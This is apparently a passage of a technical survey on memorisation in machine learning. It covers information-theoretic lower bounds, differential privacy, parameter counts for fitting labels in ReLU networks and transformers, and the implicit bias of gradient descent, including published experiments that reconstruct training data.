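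Brown and colleagues give a bound with explicit constants for next-symbol prediction. With 1,000 equally common subgroups, 1,000 training examples, strings of up to 10,000 bits and noise that flips one bit in ten, about 368 examples are singletons, with an average length of about 5,000 bits. A learner with optimal accuracy must then have at least 850,000 bits of excess memorisation. The singletons contain about 1.84 million bits, but more than half of these can count as information about the reference strings. The 850,000 bits are nearly all the uncertainty that someone who knows those strings would still have about the singletons.

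The model would need far less information if the learner had more examples or knew the distribution. In cluster labelling, a learner that knew which features were fixed could store just some of them for each cluster, and that number would grow only logarithmically with n. Without that knowledge, it has to store irrelevant features too.

### Reconstructing singletons

Brown and colleagues also tested whether simple attacks could recover the examples. They generated 500 examples of 1,000 bits each from 500 equally common clusters. Each feature had a probability of about 0.17 of being fixed. They then trained a logistic regression classifier and a neural network with one hidden layer of 1,500 units.

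The attacker knew the label of a singleton and could obtain the classifier's output probabilities for any input. One attack started from a random string and went through the bits in order, setting each to whichever value gave the target label a higher probability. The other tried both values of each bit in many random strings and took a majority vote. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions.

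| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the training set | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Error on all new examples | 36.9% | 38.4% |
| Error on new examples from singleton clusters | 2.7% | 6.0% |
| Bits wrong after the bit-by-bit attack | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Bits wrong after the voting attack | 33.1% | 2.3% |

The high error on all new examples is mostly unavoidable, since about 37% of clusters had no training example. The better attack on each classifier recovered all the bits from logistic regression and 97.7% from the neural network. Someone who knew only the fixed features and guessed the rest would get less than 60% of the bits right, so both classifiers had stored the irrelevant features too.

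The neural network also memorised training examples before it became accurate. In one training run, the attack recovered almost 90% of the singletons' bits after about 750 of the 2,000 updates, when the network still misclassified almost every new example from the singleton clusters.

### Strong data processing inequalities

Brown and colleagues' bound depends on singletons, clusters with exactly one example, which become scarce as data accumulate. With 1,000 equally common clusters and 6,900 examples, only about seven clusters are singletons. Feldman and colleagues developed a method that also works for clusters with several examples, and for real-valued features of the kind neural networks use.

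The method uses a refinement of the data processing inequality. The ordinary inequality states that processing cannot add information. If M depends on A only through B, then I(M; A) ≤ I(M; B). A strong data processing inequality holds when the relation between A and B is so weak that some information is always lost:

I(M; A) ≤ ρ I(M; B), with ρ < 1

For example, let A be a fair coin flip and B a copy that is wrong a quarter of the time. The correlation between them is ½, and ρ is its square, ¼. If M is B, it contains one bit of information about B and 0.19 bits about A, which is within the limit of 0.25. The inequality also implies that any M containing one bit of information about A must contain at least 1/ρ bits about B.

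Brown and colleagues had already used such an inequality for cluster labelling. Picking the right cluster out of k takes about log₂ k bits of information about the new example. In the hardest version of their task, the squared correlation between two examples from the same cluster is about (2 ln k)/d. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.72d bits for each singleton, or slightly less if the best learner makes some errors. They conjecture that the true figure is close to d.

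Feldman and colleagues consider one cluster at a time. The learner gets n examples, X₁ to Xₙ, from a cluster with an unknown parameter θ, such as its centre. The model M then has to distinguish a new example X of this cluster from a background example, which comes from a random cluster of the same general kind.

Accuracy requires information about the new example. If M and X were independent, the model could not accept members of the cluster more often than background examples. A model with an error rate of at most α, for α below ½, must satisfy

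I(M; X) ≥ C(α) = (1 − 2α) log₂((1 − α)/α)

This is a third of a bit at an error rate of one third, and 6.5 bits at 1%.

The model's information about X comes only from the training examples, and these are only weakly related to X. If ρₙ is the constant in the strong data processing inequality for the new example and the training set, then

I(M; X₁…Xₙ) ≥ C(α)/ρₙ

Some of this information is about θ, and the definition of excess memorisation excludes it. A second inequality, for θ and the training set, limits that part to a fraction τₙ of the whole. Subtracting it gives

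excess memorisation = I(M; X₁…Xₙ) − I(M; θ) ≥ C(α) × (1 − τₙ)/ρₙ

The bound is large when examples in the same cluster are only weakly related (small ρₙ) and when most of the information in the training set is not about θ (small τₙ).

### How the requirement falls with more data

In the Gaussian version, each example in a cluster is λθ plus noise. The d coordinates of θ are standard normal, and the noise brings the variance of each coordinate of the example to 1. Two examples from the same cluster then have a correlation of λ² in each coordinate, so their dot product is about λ²d, while the dot product of unrelated examples fluctuates by about √d. Feldman and colleagues set λ to a constant divided by d^(1/4), which makes λ²d a constant multiple of √d. One example is then enough to recognise the cluster, but only if the learner uses a large share of the coordinates.

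All the information about θ in the n examples is in their average. For normal variables, the constant in the inequality is again the squared correlation, so

τₙ = λ²n / (1 + λ²(n − 1)) and ρₙ = λ⁴n / (1 + λ²(n − 1))

Since 1 − τₙ equals (1 − λ²)/(1 + λ²(n − 1)), the denominators cancel:

(1 − τₙ)/ρₙ = (1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n)

With this choice of λ, λ⁴ is a constant divided by d, so the bound is proportional to d/n. A simple learner comes close to this bound by averaging its examples and keeping only about d/n coordinates of the average. Averaging reduces the noise, so each coordinate gives more information about the cluster and the learner needs fewer of them.

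The requirement falls much faster in the sparse Boolean version, which uses the clusters from Brown and colleagues' labelling task. Each further example rules out about half the remaining irrelevant features, so the share of fixed features among those left roughly doubles. The number of features needed to recognise a new member is inversely proportional to the square of this share, so it falls by a factor of four with each example, giving a rate of d/2²ⁿ. To get a lower bound, the proof subtracts the information about which features are fixed and their values, which can be as much as a constant times √d log d.

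The table evaluates both rates, in bits, at d = 10,000. It omits the constants, which Feldman and colleagues do not fully work out, so the figures show how the requirement scales rather than its actual size.

| Examples from the cluster | Gaussian, d/n | Sparse Boolean, d/2²ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 2,000 | no useful bound |
| 100 | 100 | rate does not apply |

In the sparse case with five examples, the rate alone would give about 10 bits, but the amount to subtract is around 1,300. Even with one example, the subtraction is about half the rate. The rate is valid only for n up to a small multiple of log d, which is about 13 here, so it doesn't apply to 100 examples. With that many examples, though, the learner can identify the fixed features almost with certainty, and storing anything else would help little.

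The Gaussian lower bound holds for all three rows. But the simple learner is known to match it only for n up to a small multiple of √d, which is 100 here, so the true requirement at 100 examples could be higher than the table suggests. Feldman and colleagues leave open what happens beyond this range, but they answer the question for a related problem in which every feature is a noisy copy of a hidden bit. There the requirement also falls roughly as d/n at first, but it drops almost to zero once n exceeds about √d log d, because a majority vote on each feature then recovers the hidden bits and the model can depend only on the cluster.

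The storage requirements add up across clusters. In the example with 1,000 clusters and 6,900 examples, a typical cluster has about seven examples. If the clusters are Gaussian with dimension 10,000, accurate learning then requires storing about 10,000/7 ≈ 1,400 bits per cluster, or 1.4 million bits in total, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Memorisation can therefore remain necessary long after the singletons have almost disappeared.

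### How well the premises fit real data

In both of Brown and colleagues' tasks, subgroups are independent, so examples from one don't show which features matter in another. Real subgroups share structure, so a network trained on many kinds of animals could learn that date stamps never matter and ignore the stamp on the only photograph of a rare bird. This should reduce the number of irrelevant features the network has to store.

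Brown and colleagues call the independence assumption a significant simplification for language and images. They believe that weaker results would hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot tell which is which. This seems plausible for a name or number that appears in only one document, but their theorems do not show how much a model would have to store in such cases.

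Brown and colleagues also design their tasks for a particular training set size n, choosing a distribution with many singletons for each n. In their uniform case, doubling the number of examples without adding clusters reduces the share of examples that are singletons from about 37% to 14%. A long-tailed distribution loses its singletons more slowly, because a larger sample also includes rarer subgroups. How much singletons matter for accuracy depends on how much of the data comes from subgroups with frequencies around 1/n. If almost all subgroups were either much more common or much rarer than that, ignoring singletons would reduce accuracy only slightly.

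Feldman and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that their results apply to large language models. A language model classifies contexts by the token that comes next. It represents each context as a list of numbers, and contexts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists and similar continuations. Text can therefore be seen as a mixture of clusters, many of them rare, and recognising a rare cluster from a few examples resembles the Gaussian problem. But the model learns these representations from all of its data, which again conflicts with the assumption of independence. A stored list of numbers could also preserve a passage's meaning without its exact wording, so the bound does not imply that a model must be able to reproduce text word for word.

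Evidence from real data is mostly about memorising labels. Feldman and Zhang's measurements of the influence of single images support the long-tail account, and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of their features. Support for the claim about whole examples still comes mainly from constructed tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes it as unclear how far results from such tasks generalise to more typical data sets.

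Brown and colleagues' theorems also do not imply that an efficient attack could recover the stored information. In their experiments such an attack did recover it, but the classifiers were small, the data were random bits, and the attacker already knew the target's label.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single example has much effect on the trained model. The usual definition, as Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, state it, compares training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set V of possible models,

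Pr[A(S) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(S′) ∈ V] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for rare exceptions and should be much smaller than 1/n. Developers usually get this guarantee by capping the effect of each example on each training step and adding random noise.

The definition limits label memorisation. Let V be the set of models that output the correct label for a certain singleton. Suppose that training without the singleton produces a model in V 10% of the time, the rate for random guessing among ten labels. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, training with the singleton can produce a model in V at most about 27% of the time (e × 10%).

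In Feldman's Zipf example, the model therefore gets at least 73% of the singletons wrong if the rest of the data does not help to predict them, which puts its error at least 6 percentage points above the optimum. At ε = 3, the definition allows the model to fit about 95% of the singletons, so the lower bound on its excess error falls to less than half a percentage point.

Privacy also limits how much content a model can store. Brown and colleagues use a bound from the privacy literature, which implies that a private learner with ε = 1 and a negligible δ has at most about 2 bits of excess memorisation per training example. In the next-symbol task with 1,000 strings, optimal accuracy required 850 bits per example, so no such learner can be optimal. Combining the two bounds shows only that the learner's error must be at least 1.1 percentage points above the optimum, which does not imply that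 private learners must be bad at the task. For comparison, all the singletons together are worth about 6 points.

In early experiments, private training reduced accuracy. Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private models reached 98% on handwritten digits and 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models trained without privacy. As the long-tail account predicts, the examples that private models got wrong were mostly outliers or atypical cases, and accuracy fell more for poorly represented subgroups. An average loss of a few points can hide a much larger loss for the people or topics with the fewest examples. Compressing a model to limit memorisation should have a similar effect.

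More data from the same subgroups eases the conflict. When a subgroup has many examples, an accurate model can rely on their average and needs little information from any one of them.

Memorisation can also become more necessary when a developer has to remove a person's data from a trained model, as privacy requirements sometimes demand, using only the deletion request and not the rest of the training set. The result should match what retraining without the deleted data would give. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives a lower bound on I(X; M) for models that support this. The bound holds because the model must contain enough information to distinguish the results that retraining could give. Suppose a model stores only the highest temperature in its training set. The sets {30, 20} and {30, 10} then give the same model, but after a request to delete 30, the correct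 answer is 20 for the first set and 10 for the second. To handle the request, the model would also have to store the second-highest temperature, which isn't needed to report the highest.

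## How separation of inputs affects the size of network needed

Accurate learners sometimes have to store the labels of individual examples, whatever kind of model they produce. The number of parameters a neural network needs to do this depends on how close together the inputs are. If two inputs are very close but have different labels, the network's output has to change sharply between them, and a network of a given size can produce only a limited number of such changes.

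The separation of a set of inputs, written δ, is the smallest distance between two distinct inputs. For images, the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. Only δ relative to the spread of the inputs matters, because multiplying every pixel value by ten raises δ without making the labels easier to fit.

Theorists ask how many parameters an architecture needs to fit any N inputs with separation δ, whichever of C labels each input has. The parameter values can differ for each choice of inputs and labels. The literature calls this memorisation, but it requires interpolating arbitrary labels.

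### From N parameters to the square root of N

A network with a number of parameters proportional to N can fit any labels to any N distinct inputs. Siegel (2023) gives a short argument in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*. Some direction gives all N inputs different positions, so the network can first map each input to its own point on a line. It then needs a zigzag function that passes through the right label at each point. Networks of ReLUs, units that compute max(0, x), can produce such functions using a few parameters per bend. Zhang and colleagues proved that 2N + d parameters suffice, where d is the number of values in each input, which comes to 103,072 parameters for the CIFAR10 training set.

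If the inputs can be arbitrarily close together, no architecture can do much better. *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) proves that for a network with P parameters, some sets of 2P + 2 inputs have labellings it cannot fit. Fitting every set of N inputs therefore takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, even if each parameter can have infinitely many digits. The difficult sets remain difficult when every input moves slightly, so they are not isolated exceptions.

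Sets that are difficult to fit may contain inputs that are extremely close together. *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) excludes such sets by limiting Δ, the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the smallest. With this limit, on the order of N^(2/3) + log₂ Δ parameters are enough to fit N inputs. For digital images, log₂ Δ is small. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so two distinct images are at least 1 apart, and two images in CIFAR10's format are at most about 14,100 apart. So log₂ Δ is below 14, no matter how many images the set contains. For ImageNet it is below 17, and Park and colleagues calculate that 0.7 million parameters are enough to fit one million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes.

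Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced the number of parameters needed to the order of √(N log N). They assume that d is at most about √N, and that 1/δ, C and the largest distance from an input to the origin grow no faster than some power of N. This is close to optimal, because a ReLU network with P parameters can fit every labelling of at most about P² inputs, even when the inputs are arranged favourably.

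The reduction in parameters disappears when inputs are extremely close. Siegel proved that if the separation δ between inputs is below e^(−cN), for a certain constant c, a ReLU network again needs a number of parameters proportional to N.

| Source | Condition on the inputs | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Siegel | All distinct | Order N is enough |
| Sontag | All distinct | At least (N − 1)/2 |
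| Park and colleagues | Ratio of distances below Δ | Order N^(2/3) + log Δ is enough |
| Vardi and colleagues | 1/δ at most a power of N | Order √(N log N) is enough |
| Siegel | δ below e^(−cN) allowed | At least N/6 |

These orders omit constant factors that matter at realistic sizes. Vardi and colleagues' network is 12 units wide, so each layer can have 156 weights and biases. For a million examples, √(N log₂ N) is about 4,500. Even if the constant factor in the number of layers were 1, the network could have about 700,000 parameters, no fewer than Park and colleagues' figure for ImageNet. The square root gives a large advantage only for much larger data sets.

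### Addresses and stored bits

Vardi and colleagues' network works like a lookup table. It first computes a weighted sum of the input's values, which gives the input a position on a line. Some choice of weights shrinks the distances between inputs by a factor of at most about N²√d. After rescaling, any two inputs are therefore at least 2 apart, and all positions lie between 0 and

R = 10 r N² √(πd) / δ

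where r is the largest distance of an input from the origin. The whole-number part of the position serves as the input's address and takes about log₂ R bits. For 50,000 distinct photographs in CIFAR10's format, an address has 55 bits, while the photograph itself has 24,576. The network can therefore fit every label while storing far too little to reconstruct the photographs.

The construction then sorts the addresses and divides them into roughly √N groups of roughly √N each. For each group, it joins the binary addresses end to end into one very long whole number, does the same with the labels, and stores both numbers in the network's parameters.

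Suppose a group contains four inputs with addresses 3, 6, 9 and 13 and labels 1, 0, 0 and 1. In four-digit binary, the addresses are 0011, 0110, 1001 and 1101. Joined together, they form the binary number for 13,981. The labels form 1001, which is 9. When the network receives the input with address 9, it retrieves both numbers and reads the addresses in order. The third address matches, so it outputs the third digit of the label number, which is 0. ReLU layers can do this because a few of them can split the leading binary digits off a number and pass on the rest.

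The network needs a few parameters per group to retrieve the numbers and a few layers per member of a group to read them. It needs fewer parameters overall because it uses the same reading layers for every group. With a million examples in 1,000 groups of 1,000, the number of parameters is proportional to 1,000 + 1,000 instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The separation δ affects network size by changing the length of the addresses. Halving δ doubles R, which adds only one bit to each address. But if δ is around e^(−N), each address has more than N bits, and reading that many bits takes too many layers.

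Siegel's lower bound shows that no other design avoids this problem. Given many points on a line at spacing δ, one can pick N/2 pairs of neighbouring points and give the two points in each pair opposite labels, so the network's output has to switch within every pair. With any one setting of the parameters, the output switches a limited number of times, so it can fit only a small share of the possible choices of pairs. The number of choices grows roughly as (1/δ)^(N/2), so when δ is tiny, a network with few parameters cannot produce enough different functions to cover them all.

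### The cost of fitting the neighbourhood too

A lookup table of this kind is useless for new data. Changing one pixel of a CIFAR10 photograph by a single grey level typically moves it billions of places along the line, where it is unlikely to match a stored address. Feldman's argument that memorising rare examples helps accuracy requires that fitting one photograph also changes the predictions for similar ones, which this table does not do.

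Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, calculate how many parameters a network needs to give every input within some radius of each example that example's label. They express the radius as a fraction ρ of half the distance between the two closest examples with different labels. If ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), the network still needs about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 photographs in CIFAR10's format, however, this limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so the radius is far smaller than one grey level in one pixel.

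The known constructions grow quickly as the radius increases. At ρ = 1/(5√d), which is 0.4% for these photographs, the number of parameters that Kim and colleagues prove sufficient is already on the order of N. They also prove that some data sets with more than d examples require at least ρ²d units in the first layer. With ρ = ½ and d = 3,072, that is 768 units with 3,072 weights each, or about 2.4 million weights. The square-root results therefore give a poor idea of the size of network needed to learn something useful from each example.

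### Width, depth and the kind of label

Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, show how the shape of a network affects the number of parameters. A network with L layers of W units has about W²L parameters. For a fixed d, Yang and Yang construct networks of many shapes that can fit any labels on N separated inputs, with

W²L² log W at most on the order of N (log(1/δ) + log C)

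Ignoring logarithms, W times L has to be about √N, so the number of parameters is about N/L. For a million examples, a very narrow network with about 1,000 layers needs on the order of 1,000 parameters, while a network with 10 layers of 100 units needs about 100,000. Using so few parameters requires depth, because a ReLU network with a fixed number of layers needs at least on the order of N/log N. In experiments by Park and colleagues, deep networks also often fitted more labels than shallow ones with a similar number of parameters. But shallow, wide networks often did better on new data when training accuracy was similar.

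Yang and Yang also partly fill the gap between ordinary separations and exponentially small ones. They prove that W²L must be at least on the order of the smaller of N and

log(1/δ) + √(N log C)

Separation therefore begins to dominate this bound when log(1/δ) exceeds about √N. Beyond that point, the number of parameters needed grows at least in proportion to log(1/δ) until it reaches N. The exact number needed in this range is unknown. For example, if log(1/δ) is N^(3/4), the lower bound is of order N^(3/4), while Yang and Yang's narrow network uses about N^(7/8) parameters.

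All these reductions in network size depend on a finite set of labels. If labels can be any real numbers in an interval, such as exact temperatures, a network needs at least N parameters to fit N inputs, however far apart the inputs are. Each setting of P parameters gives one list of N outputs, so varying the parameters produces a set of lists with at most P dimensions. If P is smaller than N, this set cannot cover the N-dimensional space of possible lists.

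### Counting the labellings

A simple count connects these theorems with information. There are C^N ways of giving N inputs one of C labels each, and a network that can fit them all needs a different setting of its parameters for each. P parameters with B bits each have 2^(PB) possible settings, so

P × B ≥ N log₂ C

This inequality holds for any fixed architecture and training method, and it does not depend on how far apart the inputs are. Well-separated inputs allow a network to have fewer parameters, but each must then be more precise.

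To be able to fit every binary labelling of a million inputs, a network needs at least a million bits in its parameters. If it has only 1,000 parameters, each must have at least 1,000 bits, or about 300 decimal digits. If it uses 16-bit parameters, a common format for large models, it needs at least 62,500 of them. A network with 1,000 16-bit parameters has at most 2^16,000 settings, so it can fit at most a fraction 2^(−984,000) of the 2^1,000,000 labellings.

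Vardi and colleagues call the number of bits in the most precise parameter the network's bit complexity. They prove that, for any ε between 0 and ½, a network with N^(1−ε) parameters needs a bit complexity of about N^ε to fit arbitrary labels on N inputs, and that this is enough, up to logarithmic factors. At ε = ½, there are about √N parameters with about √N bits each. More precision would not reduce the number of parameters needed, because P parameters cannot fit arbitrary labels on more than about P² inputs, however precise they are.

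Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network fitted random CIFAR10 labels, which carry about 166,000 bits. A few parameters of very high precision could in principle hold these labels, but they would need at least that many bits in total. The lookup table needs considerably more because it stores a 55-bit address with each label. The counting argument doesn't show whether a network could do without most of these extra bits.

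### Separated tokens in transformers

Most large language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Self-attention layers update each token's vector by adding a weighted average computed from the vectors in the sequence. Feed-forward layers process each vector separately, using the same parameters at every position.

Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, assume that the tokens, rather than the whole sequences, are separated. N sequences of n tokens are token-wise (r, δ)-separated if

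- every token vector has length at most r, and
- any two token vectors, from the same sequence or from different ones, are either identical or at least δ apart.

Two sequences may therefore differ in only one token, as "the cat purred" and "the cat slept" do. If every token in a fixed vocabulary has its own fixed vector, any collection of texts, however large, meets the condition with the same r and δ.

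Kajitsuka and Sato use "next-token prediction" to mean that each sequence has a single label, on its last token. They prove that about √N parameters are enough for this, up to logarithmic factors, if d is at most about √N and n, C and r/δ grow no faster than a power of N. The length of the sequences has almost no effect on this number because the transformer reuses the same parameters at every position. An ordinary feed-forward network that received all n vectors at once would need at least d × n parameters just to take them in.

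In Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, a feed-forward network gives each token a number, a single self-attention layer averages these numbers over the sequence, and another feed-forward network turns the average into a label. Suppose "the" gets the number 1, "cat" gets 10 and "dog" gets 100. In a sequence of fewer than ten tokens, the digits of the sum give the number of times each word occurs, so a sum of 112 means that "the" occurs twice and the other two words once each. The average gives the same information because all sequences have the same length. With powers of ten, the numbers would become enormous for a large vocabulary. Kajitsuka and Sato show that at most N distinct tokens are needed to tell N sequences apart, and that much smaller numbers can keep the sums distinct.

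The average identifies the sequence, and together with the token's own vector it identifies the token in its context. The remaining task is to find the label for a given number, which the lookup table from Vardi and colleagues does. The feed-forward layers hold the labels, while self-attention identifies the context because it is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions.

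An average ignores order. "Ann paid Bob today" and "Bob paid Ann today" contain the same tokens and end with the same one, so the theorem requires them to have the same label. If the vectors also encode positions, as they do in many transformers, the two sequences no longer contain the same vectors.

In the sequence-to-sequence setting, every token has a label. This is closer to how a language model is trained, though Kajitsuka and Sato's self-attention also averages over later tokens. With N sequences of n tokens each, there are nN labels to store, and about √(nN) parameters are enough. For a million sequences of 1,000 tokens, √N is 1,000 and √(nN) is about 31,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

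Identifying a million sequences takes only about 1,000 parameters in either setting, so the difference between the two, a factor of about 32, comes from the labels, which the feed-forward layers have to supply. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that both growth rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but for sequence-to-sequence prediction their proof covers only hardmax attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Real transformers use softmax, which spreads the weight more smoothly, and it is an open problem whether this would let them use fewer parameters.

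This division of labour is a property of one construction, and a trained transformer need not work the same way. However, *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports experimental signs of a similar division between attention and feed-forward blocks in one-layer transformers that had learned random binary sequences.

### When the labels follow the data

The results so far cover the worst case, in which the network must fit any labels on any separated inputs. Real labels usually follow some pattern. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel (2024), in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, instead ask how large a network is needed for a particular data set with two classes.

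They cover each class with balls centred on some of its examples. A ball may be almost as large as the distance from its centre to the nearest centre of the other class, so a few large balls can cover regions far from the boundary, and only examples near the boundary need small ones. Let M₋ and M₊ be the numbers of balls for the two classes, and let δ now be the smallest distance between centres of opposite classes. With all inputs within distance R of the origin, a network with two hidden layers needs on the order of

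M₋ + (R/δ) log(2M₋M₊) + Rω

units, where ω depends on how spread out the examples in each ball are, relative to the distance to the other class. The number of examples does not appear in this formula. If all the cats lie in one ball and all the dogs in another, the same size of network is enough for a hundred photographs or a hundred million. Examples of the same class can also be arbitrarily close together without making the task harder.

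The first term counts only the balls of one class, and M₊ enters only through a logarithm. Either class can play either role, so a complicated class adds few units when the other class is simple. But if the labels are random and the classes thoroughly mixed, almost every example may need its own ball. The number of units then grows at least in proportion to the size of the smaller class, which is worse than the best results for arbitrary labels. This difference between structured and random labels agrees with the counting argument, in which N log₂ C bits are needed only when every labelling must be possible.

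Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen (2026), in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets*, extend the approach to networks whose output stays the same when an image is shifted. They measure the distance between two images after shifting one to match the other as closely as possible, so shifted copies of an image count as one example.

### Existence and training

Dirksen and colleagues give a randomised algorithm that builds their network from the data in a reasonable time. Vardi and colleagues' proof specifies their network's parameters, so these can also be worked out from the data. Neither method uses gradient descent. The theorems establish that parameters producing the right outputs exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

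Gradient descent may not find the smallest networks, because their parameters have to encode long strings of digits exactly, across thousands of layers. Large models store each parameter in only 16 or 32 bits. By the counting argument, the number of arbitrary labels a network can fit at a fixed precision grows at most in proportion to its number of parameters. Unlike the theorems, experiments on trained models also depend on how well training works. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), for example, defines capacity as the largest set of facts that a model can learn with 100% training accuracy, so a low result may reflect a failure of training as well as a lack of room. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can ever fit N arbitrary labels with far fewer than N parameters.

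## What gradient descent keeps from separable data

Many settings of the parameters usually fit the same data, and gradient descent ends up at particular ones. For some classifiers, theorists can work out which ones, and in those cases the final parameters depend on only some of the training examples.

### Margins

A linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x, the sum of the input's values each multiplied by a weight. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. A training set is linearly separable if some w gives every example a score with the right sign, so that yᵢ(w·xᵢ) > 0 for all i. The margin of such a w is the distance from the boundary, where the score is zero, to the nearest training example:

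margin = minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The margin is never more than half the distance between the two closest examples with opposite labels.

If one w separates the data, so do many others. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. Its weight vector ŵ is the shortest w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. The support vectors are the examples nearest the boundary, for which this product is exactly 1.

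The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)) with s = yᵢ(w·xᵢ), never reaches zero. Once w separates the data, making it longer always lowers the loss further, so under gradient descent w grows without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out its direction. For any separable data set, any starting point and a small enough learning rate, the weights after t steps are

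w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows far more slowly than log t. The direction of w therefore approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, although neither the loss nor the algorithm explicitly includes margins. According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), this helps explain why such classifiers do well on new data, since standard theory gives better guarantees for larger margins.

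### A worked example

Soudry and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a data set whose support vectors are (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), with label +1, and the opposite points (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), with label −1. Here ŵ is (0.5, 0.5), and the margin is √2, or about 1.41. Adding a fifth example at (4, 2) with label +1 would not change ŵ, because that point lies three times as far from the boundary as the others.

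Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of yᵢxᵢ to w for every example. The multiplier is the learning rate times 1/(1 + e^s), which shrinks as the example's score s increases.

| Weights w | s, four near examples | s, fifth example | Multiplier, near | Multiplier, fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.0025 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 30 | 0.000045 | 0.00000000000009 |

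At the first step all five examples have the same multiplier, and w moves in the direction (8, 6) because the fifth example pulls it off the diagonal. By the time w reaches (5, 5), the fifth example's multiplier is about 485 million times smaller than the others. The near examples also undo its early pull. While w's first coordinate is larger than its second, (0.5, 1.5) has a lower score than (1.5, 0.5) and so gets a larger correction, which turns w back towards the diagonal. In the limit, ŵ is one eighth of the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the four near examples, and the fifth has no effect on the direction.

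Gradient descent approaches this limit very slowly. If we ignore the remainder, w needs about e¹⁰, or 22,000, steps to reach (5, 5), and about 485 million to reach (10, 10). In general, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the error in the direction may shrink only as 1/log t. A classifier trained for a realistic number of steps can therefore still carry traces of examples far from the boundary.

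The final weights also don't determine the near examples. A training set with just (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives the same ŵ. A linear classifier keeps a weighted sum of its support vectors, and many different sets of examples have the same sum.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Later work by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky extended the theorem to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a number α multiplies the output by α^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks have this property if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer. The extension assumes two classes, logistic loss, gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, and training that at some point classifies every example correctly. The parameters then approach, in direction, a θ that satisfies

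θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

where ∇f(xᵢ; θ) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. The coefficient λᵢ is zero unless example i is on the margin, meaning that its output is as close to zero as that of any training example. So "nearest the boundary" now refers to the network's output rather than to distance between images.

The result is weaker than for linear classifiers because the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions), but other parameters may have a larger margin. However, the sum of gradients includes a separate gradient for each margin example, and each gradient has one entry per parameter, so the sum can hold much more detail than a sum of inputs.

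### Recovering training images from the parameters

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, treated the parameters in this equation as known and the training images as unknown, then searched for images and coefficients that would make the two sides agree. The search starts from random noise and needs neither the training data nor any queries to the classifier, though it does use the fact that pixel values lie in a fixed range.

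The main classifiers each had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and trained on 500 images. One separated vehicles from animals in CIFAR10, with a test accuracy of 77.6%, and the other separated odd from even handwritten digits in MNIST, with a test accuracy of 88.0%. Both fitted their training sets perfectly. The CIFAR10 network has about 4.07 million parameters, each of which gives one equation. The 500 photographs and their coefficients make up about 1.54 million unknowns, so there are more equations than unknowns.

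Haim and colleagues recovered dozens of training images from these networks, somewhat noisy but close to the originals. The networks had therefore memorised examples as well as labels, even though the labels were correct and the task required only one bit per image. The images that were reconstructed well lay on the margin, as the theory predicts. An older method, which looks for inputs that produce an extreme output, gave only blurry images typical of a class.

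The evidence has limits. The experimenters ran the search 100 times, which produced 100,000 candidate images for each classifier, and picked out the best by comparing them with the real training set, which an outsider couldn't do. Recovery was also harder with more training images and with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

*Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other losses. Still, *ImpMIA* (2025) describes all such reconstructions as limited to a few thousand training examples and mostly to simple networks. It instead uses the same equation for membership inference, testing which examples from a candidate pool best fit the parameters.

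### Other training sets with the same parameters

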